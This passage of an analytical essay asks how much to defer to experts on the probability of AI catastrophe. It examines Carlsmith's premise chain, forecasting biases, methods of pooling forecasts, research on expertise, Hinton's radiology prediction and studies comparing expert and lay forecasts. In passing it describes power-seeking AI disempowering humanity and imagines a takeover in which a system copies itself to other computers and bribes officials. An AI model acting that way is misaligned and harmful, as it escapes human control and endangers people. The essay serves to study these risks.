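A chain of assumptions can turn an expert's small advantage at each step into a large one overall, which is the opposite of what Tarar's argument requires. If the layperson is off by a factor of 1.5 at each step and the expert by 1.2, the layperson's error factor is 1.25 times the expert's after one step. After six steps with errors in the same direction, it is almost four times as large.

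If a reader averages the logarithms of the two forecasts, the earlier weighting formula gives a weight of 0.83 to the expert who is better at every step. This best weight is the same for one step as for six, because both forecasters' error variances grow in proportion, but using the wrong weight adds more error in a long chain. For the expert who is better at only two steps out of six, the best weight is 0.58 if errors are independent, which is fairly close to Tarar's equal weights.

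The factors are a simplification, because no probability can exceed 100%. Carlsmith's 95%, for example, can't be too low by a factor of 1.5. If all his figures were too high by a factor of 1.5, the right answer would be 0.45%. If all were too low by that factor, or by as much as the 100% limit allows, it would be 34%. Carlsmith ran his own test with low-end and high-end figures for each premise and got a range from about 1% to about 40%.

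A range that wide is normal when many estimates are multiplied together. The pseudonymous blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that multiplying many values with independent errors tends to produce a lognormal distribution, with results spread over several orders of magnitude. Two careful people can therefore differ tenfold on the probability of AI catastrophe without differing greatly on any one premise. Carlsmith and the superforecasters, however, disagreed sharply about one step, so their gap did not arise this way.

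### How many steps one expert's knowledge covers

Judging by Carlsmith's reasons for his figures, his first premise depends on the pace of AI research, and his third largely on how well developers can control what a system learns to pursue. A machine-learning researcher should have an advantage in judging both, and probably some advantage on the second, which is partly about which designs are useful.

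On the fourth premise, Carlsmith expects early accidents to serve as warnings, and he considers regulation, market pressure and the number of reckless actors. He is pessimistic about international coordination and cites climate change as a reason. A political scientist or a historian of industrial accidents might judge these matters better than someone who trains neural networks. The fifth premise depends on whether governments and companies could still regain control after a trillion-dollar disaster, and the sixth is mostly an ethical question.

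An AI researcher may therefore resemble the expert who is better at two or three of the six steps. The weight of 0.58 depends on error sizes invented for the example, so it can't be applied to real researchers. But the example shows that someone whose only advantage is knowledge of AI systems could deserve much less than full deference on AI catastrophe.

A survey gives some evidence of where experts differ from other people. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an essay for a contest run by the grantmaker Future Fund, put a modified version of Carlsmith's premises to 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as fully or marginally expert. It asked them to assume that someone invents AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work). On most steps, the experts' average was close to the whole group's. They differed most on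 whether a misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity, to which the experts gave an average probability of 76% and the whole group 57%. That step concerns society's response at least as much as it concerns AI. The essay suggests that the gap may be a selection effect, since people who already find AI worrying are more likely to put in the time to become expert.

One way round the problem is to ask different experts about different steps. A reader could take probabilities for the first and third premises from AI researchers and for the fourth and fifth from people who study governments and disasters, then multiply. That isn't possible with a single p(doom) figure, because only the forecaster can tell which step produced it. The method would still be awkward in practice, because political scientists would need AI researchers' help to picture systems that don't yet exist before judging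 how governments would respond to them.

### Biases that raise the estimate and biases that lower it

People often ignore the product rule when they judge a story as a whole. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination, and asked students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

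Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 participants to estimate probabilities for the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times the first's. Adding the invasion made the scenario easier to believe, even though requiring a second event can't make a scenario more likely.

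A vivid account of an AI takeover could have the same effect. A reader may find the story more convincing with each detail about how a system copies itself to other computers, earns money and bribes officials. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps corrects this, because each extra condition can only lower the total probability or leave it unchanged.

Listing alternatives can also raise an estimate. According to support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people judge the probability of a description, not of the event itself, and a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. They found that people attributed 58% of deaths to natural causes, but when others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. Psychologists call this unpacking. An AI researcher who can name twenty ways for a system to go wrong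 might unpack the danger without meaning to. If experts do exaggerate the risks of their own field, as Tarar claims, this may be one reason.

Splitting an event into stages can make it seem less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned of AI catastrophe for over two decades, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who wants to show that an event is unlikely can list many steps, give each a moderate probability and multiply them to get a result close to zero.

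Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of premises can make the conclusion seem less likely than it is, for several reasons. Carlsmith mentions that people may struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they treat the steps as less correlated than they are. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. A forecaster who never goes above 90% will give a chain of ten steps at most about 35%, and a chain of twenty at most about 12%. If each step is in fact 99% likely, the right answers are about 90% and 82%. Finally, the conclusion may come true even if some of the premises are false.

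In 2015 Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver assumed that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate who has survived three stages has probably shown some strength that will help in the fourth. If the chances had instead been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, the product would have been 13%. Silver later acknowledged that his reasoning was wrong, though Trump's win doesn't prove that the 2% was, since events with a 2% chance do happen. titotal doesn't conclude that forecasters should avoid breaking a forecast into stages, because ignoring the stages would have made earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain look too likely to win.

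Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, raised the same worry about AI in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He multiplied the probabilities of three steps and got 77%, against Carlsmith's 5%. He thought even this figure was probably too low, partly because he hadn't properly allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy. He also thought the gap between the two estimates was too large to come from method alone, and attributed it to real disagreement about AI.

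Carlsmith tried to check for the bias by cutting his argument from six premises to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. He admits this is weak evidence that he avoided the bias, because he was used to thinking in six premises and tried to keep his answers consistent. In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he also defended splitting the claim up, because a forecaster who doesn't may overlook how many things have to go wrong.

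The survey in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Respondents estimated each step and also directly estimated the chance that an out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe. The direct estimates averaged 23.2%, while the product of the average step estimates was 18.7%. For self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky predicts, but they are small compared with the tenfold differences common in this debate. However, respondents answered both kinds of question in one sitting, so they may have made their answers agree.

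### Alternative routes to the same outcome

A product gives the probability of one route. If several routes lead to the same outcome, the total is the probability that at least one of them succeeds. For independent routes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, that is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

If an outcome can be reached by five independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23%. That chance is lower if the routes tend to succeed or fail together, and it falls to 5% if they always do.

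Carlsmith therefore calls his product a lower bound, even for AI systems that seek power before 2070. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that his second premise assumes. He also leaves out people misusing AI that they control. But he adds only a percentage point or two for the missing routes to a power-seeking catastrophe, because he would be much less worried if he learned that any of his premises was false.

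*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's approach with a later argument by Soares, in which any one of several conditions is enough for catastrophe. The choice between them can determine which outcome looks unlikely. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith asks what it takes to reach a catastrophe rather than what it takes to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If reaching that safe state takes three achievements with an 80% chance each, the same method of giving each step a moderate probability makes safety look doubtful, with a chance of only 51%.

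Carlsmith's appendix includes versions of his argument that count the ways things could go well, and they give about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. But these versions negate his original premises one at a time, so they follow the same chain and couldn't have revealed the bias that Lifland describes.

Carlsmith's argument doesn't rely on two of the assumptions on Tarar's list, that the superintelligence is centralised and that it decides to destroy humanity. It allows for many separate systems whose combined actions leave people without power, and the systems can seek that power as a means to other goals. A forecaster should include an assumption in the multiplication only if the outcome can't happen without it. Knowing which assumptions are necessary is a form of expertise, and a layperson who uses the wrong list can be far off even with a good probability for every item.

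### Longer horizons

More assumptions lower a probability, but more time raises it. If an event has the same chance *r* of happening each year, given that it hasn't happened yet, the chance that it happens within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ

A risk of 1% a year comes to 9.6% over ten years, 39.5% over fifty and 63.4% over a century. The century figure is below the 100% that simple addition would give because each year's 1% applies only if the event hasn't already happened. We can learn only from old forecasts whether forecasters raise their estimates this way over longer periods.

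The formula assumes a constant yearly risk, which may not hold for AI catastrophe. The risk could be near zero until someone builds a sufficiently powerful system, and could fall again once people learn to control it. Still, Carlsmith says his figure would be higher for dates later than 2070. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, compared with the 1% they gave Carlsmith's scenario by 2070, though the two questions define the systems differently.

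A long horizon also affects errors differently from a long chain of assumptions. Someone who estimates a yearly risk of 1% at 1.5% is wrong by a factor of 1.5 for the first year. Over a century, they would estimate the risk at 78% when the correct figure is 63%, so the factor shrinks to 1.2. Tarar's time limit and his complaint about assumptions are therefore separate objections. An expert's knowledge can still go out of date, but extra years don't multiply errors the way extra premises do.

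### How pooling changes the headline figure

The method used to combine several people's answers can greatly change the resulting forecast. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, multiplying the average answers to each step gives 18.7%, while the essay's headline figure, from the same 42 people, is 1.6%.

The author borrowed the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who used it in 2018 on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilisations in so large a universe. A computer picks one respondent's answer to the first step at random, picks again for each later step, and multiplies the six answers. The author repeated this 5,000 times. One very low answer makes the product tiny, and high answers can't make up for it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged. About half the products were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or more.

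The drop to 1.6% comes from using the geometric mean of the odds instead of the plain average. Random sampling doesn't cause it, because when the computer draws each answer independently, the plain average of the products equals the product of the averages in the long run. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. To find the geometric mean of *n* odds, one multiplies them together and takes the *n*th root, then converts the result back into a probability. For forecasts of 0.1% and 40%, the plain average is about 20%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 2.5%.

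Which average is right depends on what the numbers represent. The essay describes the simulated results as worlds we might live in. Suppose a coin toss decides whether we live in a world with a 0.1% risk or one with a 40% risk. In 2,000 such cases, about 401 would end in catastrophe, or 20%. Someone who offered bets at 2.5% would lose heavily. The geometric mean is easier to defend for pooling several people's opinions about the same risk. But most of the 5,000 products combine answers from different people, so they don't represent any one person's opinion. The author concedes that the plain average and the median are both higher than 1.6%, and prefers that readers look at the whole distribution rather than any single figure.

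Mixing different respondents' answers causes another problem. Suppose a worrier gives all six steps 90% and a sceptic gives them all 30%. The worrier's product is 53% and the sceptic's is 0.07%, so the average of their products is 27%. But their average answer to each step is 60%, and 0.6⁶ is only 4.7%. Multiplying the averages doesn't account for the fact that people who worry about one step tend to worry about the others. This might explain why respondents' direct estimates were higher than the product of their averages, even if no multiple-stage fallacy was involved. The author admits that random sampling is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated, and thinks this can be fixed but is beyond his own statistical skill.

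The survey had other weaknesses. Respondents understood "alignment" in different ways, and the questions followed a single model, which assumes that only one AGI ever matters. To check whether the result depended on the number of steps, the author merged some of them, leaving four, and the geometric mean hardly changed.

In this survey, the method of averaging affected the result far more than whether experts got extra weight. Counting only the self-described experts raises the product of the averages from 18.7% to 29.6%, a factor of 1.6. Switching to the geometric mean of the odds lowers the figure for the whole group by a factor of about 12.

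## Research on expertise: when it forms and how an outsider can recognise it

How much weight an expert deserves depends on how large their errors are, and nobody can yet measure the errors in forecasts of AI catastrophe. Psychologists have studied an indirect test, which is whether someone's work has given them the chance to become good at a given kind of judgment. Philosophers have asked what other evidence an outsider could use.

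### Two conditions for skilled judgment

Gary Klein studied fire commanders and other professionals whose quick judgments were often right, while Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which people's intuitions were often wrong. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they give two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough for observable signs to indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick and clear feedback. The second condition partly depends on the first because, as Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

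Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases identified the signs, some of which hadn't yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock pickers fail the first condition. If public information could predict a share's future price, traders would already have acted on it and moved the price.

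Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He was infecting them by feeling their tongues without washing his hands. A forecaster of AI catastrophe could face the opposite problem, because a warning that leads people to take effective precautions will look like a false alarm.

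Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, used differences between tasks to explain why researchers disagreed about experts. Those who studied decision-making had looked mainly at fields that deal with human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, and found poor performance. Those who studied thinking had looked at fields with unchanging subject matter, such as physics, and found real skill. Kahneman and Klein summarise his lists:

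| Evidence of expertise | Poor performance despite experience | Some of each |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

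Kahneman and Klein think most professions belong in the last column. An auditor may be good at judging unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise. Because one job involves many tasks, it is more useful to judge expertise by task than by job title.

| Task | Is the environment regular? | Can the forecaster learn from feedback? |
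|---|---|---|
| A radiologist reads a scan | Largely, because a disease tends to look similar from patient to patient | Yes, from thousands of scans, though only some patients have a biopsy or later scan that shows who was right |
| A weather forecaster predicts tomorrow's rain | Yes, though chance remains | Yes, every day |
| Someone forecasts AI catastrophe | Unclear, because AI systems and the institutions around them keep changing | No, because no such catastrophe has happened |

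AI researchers get quick feedback on other tasks, such as whether a new training method works. Kahneman worries that professionals in this position become confident because they get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments, then carry that confidence over to long-term judgments, on which feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. How sure a researcher sounds about AI catastrophe is therefore a poor guide to how much they know about it.

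In many fields with weak regularities, a simple statistical formula can replace the expert. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared formulas with professionals' judgments. Formulas did better in 63 studies and professionals in 8, while the other 65 showed no difference. But a formula needs a body of similar past cases, and forecasters of AI catastrophe don't have one.

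Kahneman and Klein's two conditions apply only to intuitive forecasts. An astronomer can predict an asteroid strike without having practised on others, by calculating from a theory of gravity that other observations have confirmed. Experts on AI catastrophe could in principle do the same, but they have no theory of AI and society that has passed comparable tests. The conditions are therefore a good reason to distrust an AI researcher's intuition about the year 2100, but not to prefer a layperson's, since the layperson has had no feedback either and knows less about AI.

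### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Someone can know how a technology works without knowing what society will do with it. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten, according to a longer quotation in the Australian magazine Inside Story.

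The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers finding Hinton's argument compelling. He now separates Hinton's forecast that software would take over diagnosis, which was within his field, from the advice to stop training radiologists. That advice also depended on many things outside Hinton's expertise, such as what else radiologists do and how regulators and insurers would treat the software.

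Ten years after the forecast, the United States has more radiologists, and employers are still recruiting. The number in active practice has grown by about 10%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. In May 2026, a recruitment site counted 7,469 open posts, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. The average salary rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. Training has also expanded, with a record 1,208 residency places in 2025, according to Gans. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, though technicians take the scans and radiologists read them.

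Some of this growth has little to do with AI. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) attributes the rising demand for scans to an ageing population and more cancer. Payment rules also protect the profession, because the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

In June 2026 Hinton said his forecast had been "way early" and gave two reasons, which Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) quotes. First, he hadn't foreseen that hospitals would do more scans once AI made each one cheaper to interpret. Second, he knew too little about the job. He had based his idea of it on a former student who disliked dealing with people and had found a post that consisted only of reading scans. Most radiologists do much more than that. Gans cites an estimate that diagnosis takes only about a third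 of their time, with the rest going to supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching.

Hinton's technical forecast has held up better than his advice. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and put urgent scans first, and some that draft a preliminary interpretation. But Gans, writing after the 2025 residency figures came out, notes that most models still looked for a single finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have had to switch between dozens of them to cover a day's work. Business Today's *AI job losses or new opportunities* (2026) reports that Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually. His error about the technology so far is mostly one of timing, but he got the direction of employment wrong.

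The people who did better were generalists, not laypeople. Gans and his co-authors, economists writing about medicine and AI, had studied what radiologists do, which was the part of the question that Hinton had skipped. Their book *Prediction Machines* (2018) concluded that people would keep at least five roles in medical imaging in the short and medium term, but left open whether radiologists would fill them. This supports asking different experts about different steps of a forecast, as the chain of premises in Carlsmith's argument also suggested.

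A single case can't show how often AI researchers make this mistake, and writers retell this one because it went so badly. Hinton also backed neural networks for decades while much of his field doubted them, and anyone who picked that forecast instead would conclude that he forecasts better than most. The radiology case does show how slowly people learn from long-range forecasts. Hinton waited most of a decade for clear evidence that his view of the job was wrong, and an AI catastrophe could leave nobody to learn from the result.

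### Choosing between two experts

Suppose a layperson hears one AI researcher put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and another put it at 0.1%, and must decide which to trust. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) calls this the novice/two-expert problem. Unlike a scientist assessing a colleague's claims, a novice can't check them against their own knowledge of the subject, so Goldman suggests five other kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

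Arguments help a novice least when they depend on facts that only specialists can check. Goldman thinks the novice can still learn something by watching experts debate. If one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. But Goldman warns that a polished speaker can give the same impression without knowing more.

A further difficulty with AI catastrophe is that the side that wins the debate may simply have put in more hours. Nuño Sempere's *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes a colleague from his forecasting group, Samotsvety, who compares the debate to Christian apologetics. Apologists can rebut all the common objections, and their opponents often haven't heard the rebuttals, partly because far more people work full-time on defending Christianity than on attacking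 it. Laypeople can still use arguments about matters they are able to judge, such as whether governments tend to act after a disaster.

Agreement among experts counts for less than the number of experts suggests. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Suppose Dana is 80% likely to believe a claim if it is true and 20% likely if it is false. Learning that she believes it multiplies the odds by 80/20, or 4, which takes a reader from 50% to 80%. If Eli then agrees, the odds change by the factor

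P(Eli agrees | Dana believes it and it is true) / P(Eli agrees | Dana believes it and it is false)

If Eli is as reliable as Dana and worked independently, this factor is also 4, and the reader should move to 94%. If Eli believes whatever Dana believes, the factor is 1, and the reader should stay at 80%. The same holds if Eli copies her only 40% of the time, provided he is no more likely to copy her when she is right. Eli's agreement adds some support if he examined her reasons and would have noticed a mistake.

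David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The principle fails, for instance, if Eli chose to follow Dana because he is good at recognising reliable people, since his support is then evidence that she is reliable. Many people who study AI risk have read the same few authors, so their agreement is some evidence, but much weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments.

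Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, so they raise a similar problem. A university awards a doctorate when established researchers judge that the student has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone understands how AI systems learn, but weak evidence that they know how states would respond to a dangerous system. No institution can certify skill at forecasting AI catastrophe, because none has a way to test it.

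A novice can often identify an expert's interests more easily than judge the expert's competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In AI, a company's employees may want to play down the dangers of its products or exaggerate how powerful they are, while people at safety organisations depend on donors who believe the danger is serious. A reader can use these interests to discount particular people, but can rarely use them to settle which side is right, since both have something to gain. Goldman considers a bias shared across a whole field worse than an individual's, because a novice who consults more members of the field will encounter the same bias.

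Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise a novice can get. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only a specialist can tell today whether it is true, but anyone there on the day will be able to check. A novice who sees someone get many such predictions right can infer that the person has special knowledge, even though the novice has none of it. The novice can then place some trust in people that expert has trained or recommended.

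No one has a track record on AI catastrophe itself. AI researchers can build one on nearer questions, such as when a system will pass a given test. That would be good evidence that they understand technical progress, but weaker evidence that they understand the political steps. Of Goldman's five sources of evidence, track records on nearer questions and known interests are therefore the most usable for AI catastrophe, and credentials help with the technical premises. All five are weaker here than they would be for choosing between two surgeons.

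### When to adopt an expert's probability

Philosophers have also tried to define what it means to defer to someone. On a definition that Haim Gaifman proposed in 1988, a reader treats a person as an expert about a claim *A* if, on learning that person's probability, the reader would adopt it:

P(*A* | the expert's probability for *A* is *x*) = *x*

Many people treat a weather forecaster this way. If the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain and they know nothing else, they believe 70%. Carla, the alarmist in the earlier example about coups, isn't an expert in this demanding sense, because a reader who knew her habits would correct her figures. An AI researcher can also fail this test and still deserve far more weight than a layperson.

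In *Two Mistakes About Credence and Chance* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall distinguished two reasons for deferring to an expert. A database expert has more evidence, like a doctor who has seen a patient's test results. An analyst expert is better at judging what the evidence supports, like a specialist who hasn't met the patient but understands the disease. Goldman similarly defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs and the skill to apply them to new questions.

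Deferring to an analyst takes an extra step, because the analyst may not know everything the reader knows. The reader should adopt the analyst's probability for *A* given the reader's own evidence *E*:

P(*A* | *E*, and the analyst's probability for *A* given *E* is *x*) = *x*

For example, a diplomat who expects governments to agree on strict limits for AI should ask an AI researcher how likely catastrophe would be under those limits, rather than simply adopt the researcher's overall estimate.

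The distinction also affects how much a reader should update when experts agree. Suppose a reader starts at 5% and hears two experts each say 30%. If both experts also started at 5% and saw separate, independent evidence, each one's evidence multiplied the odds by about 8, and the reader should combine the two to reach about 78%. If both are analysts who read the same published papers, the second adds no new evidence, and the reader should stay near 30%. Most debate about AI catastrophe uses public evidence, so experts who agree are usually closer to the second case.

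Over a long horizon, experts lose much of the advantage that comes from knowing more facts. An engineer who has tested an unreleased AI model knows things that outsiders don't, but within a year or two the model may be public or obsolete, and that knowledge will then be worth little. By contrast, an explanation of why any system trained in a certain way tends to seek power could still matter in 2060, if people still train systems that way.

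The analyst's advantage is more likely to last, because sound reasoning about evidence doesn't go out of date. Part of it is general skill, such as using base rates and multiplying conditional probabilities correctly, which people can practise on short-range questions with quick feedback. Domain experts aren't the only people with this skill, and a good generalist may have more of it. But judging what evidence about AI implies for society also takes knowledge of the subject, and Kahneman and Klein's problem applies to that part, since no one has had feedback on such judgments at long range. Outsiders will therefore find it hardest to verify the kind of expertise that is most likely to survive a long horizon.

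### How people become experts on AI risk

Few people study AI catastrophe for years unless they already think it is a serious possibility. Sempere sees this as a reason to doubt high estimates. He writes that a small, intelligent community has spent a great deal of time finding arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, but no community has put the same effort into finding counterarguments. Someone who hears the case and puts the risk at one in a million will probably work on something else. Sempere's colleague calls this "bouncing off" and gives the examples of neuroscientists, machine-learning engineers and policy specialists who find parts of the case implausible.

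This can raise the average estimate in the field even if nobody reasons badly. Suppose equal numbers of people examine the evidence and arrive at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. Their average is about 15%. If only those who said 20% or more take up the subject as a career, the average in the field will be 35%.

Persuasion can add to the effect. Sempere has heard people who are very worried about AI say that each newcomer rejects their view for a different reason, so they can win newcomers over one at a time. But a group that answers each objection separately may never face all of them together. He also notes that people often become more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the community lives, and he suspects social pressure is the reason. His evidence here is mostly personal observation, and he concedes that he was partly arguing against views from 2016 to 2019 that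 perhaps nobody still holds. He put the chance of doom at around 10%, so he doubts estimates of 70% or 80% but accepts that the risk is serious.

Selection affects who becomes a sceptic too. People who find AI dangerous may refuse to work on making it more powerful, which would leave the companies that build it with fewer worried staff. People who hear the arguments, find them unconvincing and move on have usually spent little time on them, and Sempere's colleague admits that their reasons probably wouldn't be very strong if someone pressed them. He thinks they might do much better after years of work. He also points out that a position isn't false just because its defenders have put more work into arguing for it, since defenders of evolution have built up a similar stock of answers to creationists.

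Discounting experts for bias also doesn't make laypeople better informed. If selection has doubled the experts' average, a reader who halves it still has an estimate from people who know the subject. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, cites evidence that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and he takes this as a reason to distrust appeals to expert opinion. But biases that both groups share are no reason to move weight from one to the other. Mizrahi has also argued that expert judgments under uncertainty are no more likely to be true than novices' judgments. That would support Tarar if it held for forecasts, which we can test with scored forecasts.

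Nobody knows how large the correction should be. Paying people to study the question regardless of their initial views would help. Good Judgment did roughly this when it recruited superforecasters to assess Carlsmith's premises, and their estimate was 1%, well below his 5%. Selection could explain this gap, but so could other differences between the superforecasters and Carlsmith, such as how much they knew about AI or how they treated long chains of premises.

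## Forecasts scored within about five years

The best-known evidence against expert forecasters is Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Its findings were more specific than the claim many people remember it for, that experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. For almost twenty years, Tetlock asked experts to rate three possible outcomes of political and economic events on a scale from 0 to 10 (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). They might judge whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between.

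The experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. They barely beat a forecaster who gives every outcome a one-in-three chance. They were no more accurate in their own field than outside it, and more years of experience didn't help. But they beat Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for unsophisticated forecasters.

Tetlock's comparison across fields was between domain experts and generalists, since a specialist on China who forecasts a Brazilian election is still a professional who follows politics. It therefore can't show how the public would have done. The undergraduates, whom the popular summary leaves out, were the closest group to laypeople, but students at a selective university probably know more about politics than most people do.

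The comparison with chance is also a harder test than it sounds, because giving each of three outcomes a one-third probability is a cautious forecast. It gets a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better), while putting 100% on an outcome chosen at random averages 0.44. Suppose an expert picks the right outcome half the time but always gives the favourite 80% and the other two 10% each. That expert averages 0.25, which is worse than equal thirds despite picking correctly more often than chance. With 50% on the favourite and 25% on each of the others, the same expert would average 0.21. A poor result against equal thirds can therefore come from overconfidence as well as ignorance.

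Good forecasters differed from bad ones in their style of thinking. Tetlock called experts who applied one big idea to everything hedgehogs, and those who drew on many smaller and sometimes conflicting ideas foxes. Foxes had better calibration and better discrimination, which is similar to resolution. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% as much as Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. This may be a reason to give less weight to an AI researcher whose forecast rests on a single theory, whatever their credentials.

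The experts the public hears most often may be the wrong ones to rely on. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) cites Tetlock's finding that experts who advised policymakers and gave interviews more often tended to be more overconfident. Tetlock suggested that confident experts both attract attention and seek it out.

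In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with the journalist Dan Gardner, Tetlock said that the accuracy of the experts in his earlier study had fallen towards chance by about five years out. Tarar's five-year limit may come from this. But an overconfident expert can score no better than someone who gives three possible outcomes equal probabilities and still know more than a layperson, so the decline alone doesn't show that the two deserve equal weight.

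### Experts against the public

In studies that compare experts with laypeople, the experts have usually forecast more accurately. DellaVigna and Pope (2016), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, measured how hard nearly 10,000 online workers tried at a simple task under 18 treatments, which varied pay and psychological motives such as comparison with peers. They showed academic experts the results of three treatments and asked them to forecast the other 15. Of the 314 experts they contacted, 208 gave a full set of forecasts. So did 147 doctoral students in economics, 158 undergraduates, 160 business students and 762 online workers. The horizon was short because everyone was forecasting the results of one experiment.

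A typical expert's forecast missed by about 8% of the average score on the task. The undergraduates were somewhat less accurate than the experts, the business students were significantly less accurate, and the online workers were much less accurate. Among academics, more expertise didn't improve accuracy. Doctoral students were at least as accurate as the experts, full professors were if anything less accurate than assistant professors, and having published on a treatment's topic made no difference. The experts had wrongly expected the most cited academics to do best.

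Laypeople did much better when DellaVigna and Pope scored only the order in which each forecaster placed the treatments. In every group, the typical person's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true one. The online workers' average forecast had a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the experts' average. Laypeople knew roughly which treatments would work best but misjudged how hard people would try overall. Their weakness resembled poor calibration more than poor resolution, which gives Tarar some support. But a probability of AI catastrophe is a single level with nothing to rank it against, and laypeople were worse at judging levels than rankings.

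Chu, Voelkel and colleagues (2024), in *Academics are more specific, and practitioners more sensitive, in forecasting interventions*, found that academics and practitioners, who work on the problem directly, both forecast better than the public. They collected 14,076 forecasts from 1,181 people about attempts to reduce hostility between American parties and support for undemocratic practices and political violence. They compared these forecasts with the results of an experiment on 32,059 people that tested 75 possible effects. Academics less often expected an ineffective intervention to work, while practitioners missed fewer of the interventions that did work.

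Practical experience doesn't always produce such skill. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) report that members of the same profession, political practitioners, poorly predict which messages persuade the public. Even within politics, the value of an expert's forecast seems to depend on the exact task, as Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise suggests.

In a German study, *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 economics professors and a representative sample of 1,024 adults to forecast what share of the population would favour higher spending on schools. They ran the survey in 2020. One group of respondents got no information, a second learned how much the state spent per pupil, and a third could click a link to find out.

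| Group in the survey | Share who favoured more spending | Professors' average forecast | Public's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
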